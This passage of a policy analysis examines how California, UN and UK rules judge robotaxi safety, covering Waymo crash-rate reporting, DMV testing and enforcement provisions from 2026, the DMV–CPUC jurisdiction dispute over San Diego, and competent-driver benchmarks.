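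The change also makes crash rates harder to compare over time. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop may come from better driving, but some must come from the narrower definition of a reportable crash.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's DMV must be satisfied that self-driving cars don't pose an unreasonable risk before it allows a company to deploy them. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must submit a structured safety case and complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it applies to deploy ordinary-sized cars. This testing won't reveal many edge cases. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million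 miles has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in 50,000, so the company must rely mostly on the safety case to show that the risk is acceptable.

The rules are more useful once something unexpected has happened. Police can send the company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when a car commits a moving violation. A series of notices about school buses could reveal a fault before a child is hurt, but only if officers see the violations. Companies must also report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars. These data could reveal needless stops that don't lead to a crash.

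The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive, so it no longer has to choose between ignoring a fault and suspending the whole service. A narrow restriction can satisfy both standards.

Other provisions cover emergencies that nobody can specify in advance. Local officials can declare a zone closed to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave. It must also answer first responders within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, one dispatcher waited far longer than that.

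When agencies split responsibility for robotaxis, such events can still go unaddressed. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut. San Diego's transit operator then objected to the state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. CPUC staff ruled the protest out of scope in August 2026 because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's city council has since voted to ask the state for a say in when and how robotaxis operate.

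### The competent driver in international rules

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 measures a system against a competent human driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 measures it against a "careful and competent" one. This comparison excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the human average easy to beat.

The UN definition covers only situations that are "reasonably expected", so a regulator would have to decide whether the developer should have expected a situation it did not foresee. A developer should surely expect a vehicle under tow on a city street. Whether it should expect a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned is more debatable, although a competent driver who had never seen one would still have kept clear of it.

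Comparing robotaxis with a competent driver also leaves open whether to judge them on their overall record or in each situation separately. The robotaxis in the school-bus example might well be safer than a competent driver over a whole year, but they would certainly be less safe at the bus stop. A regulator who compares total injuries would approve them, while one who compares each situation would not approve them for school-bus routes.
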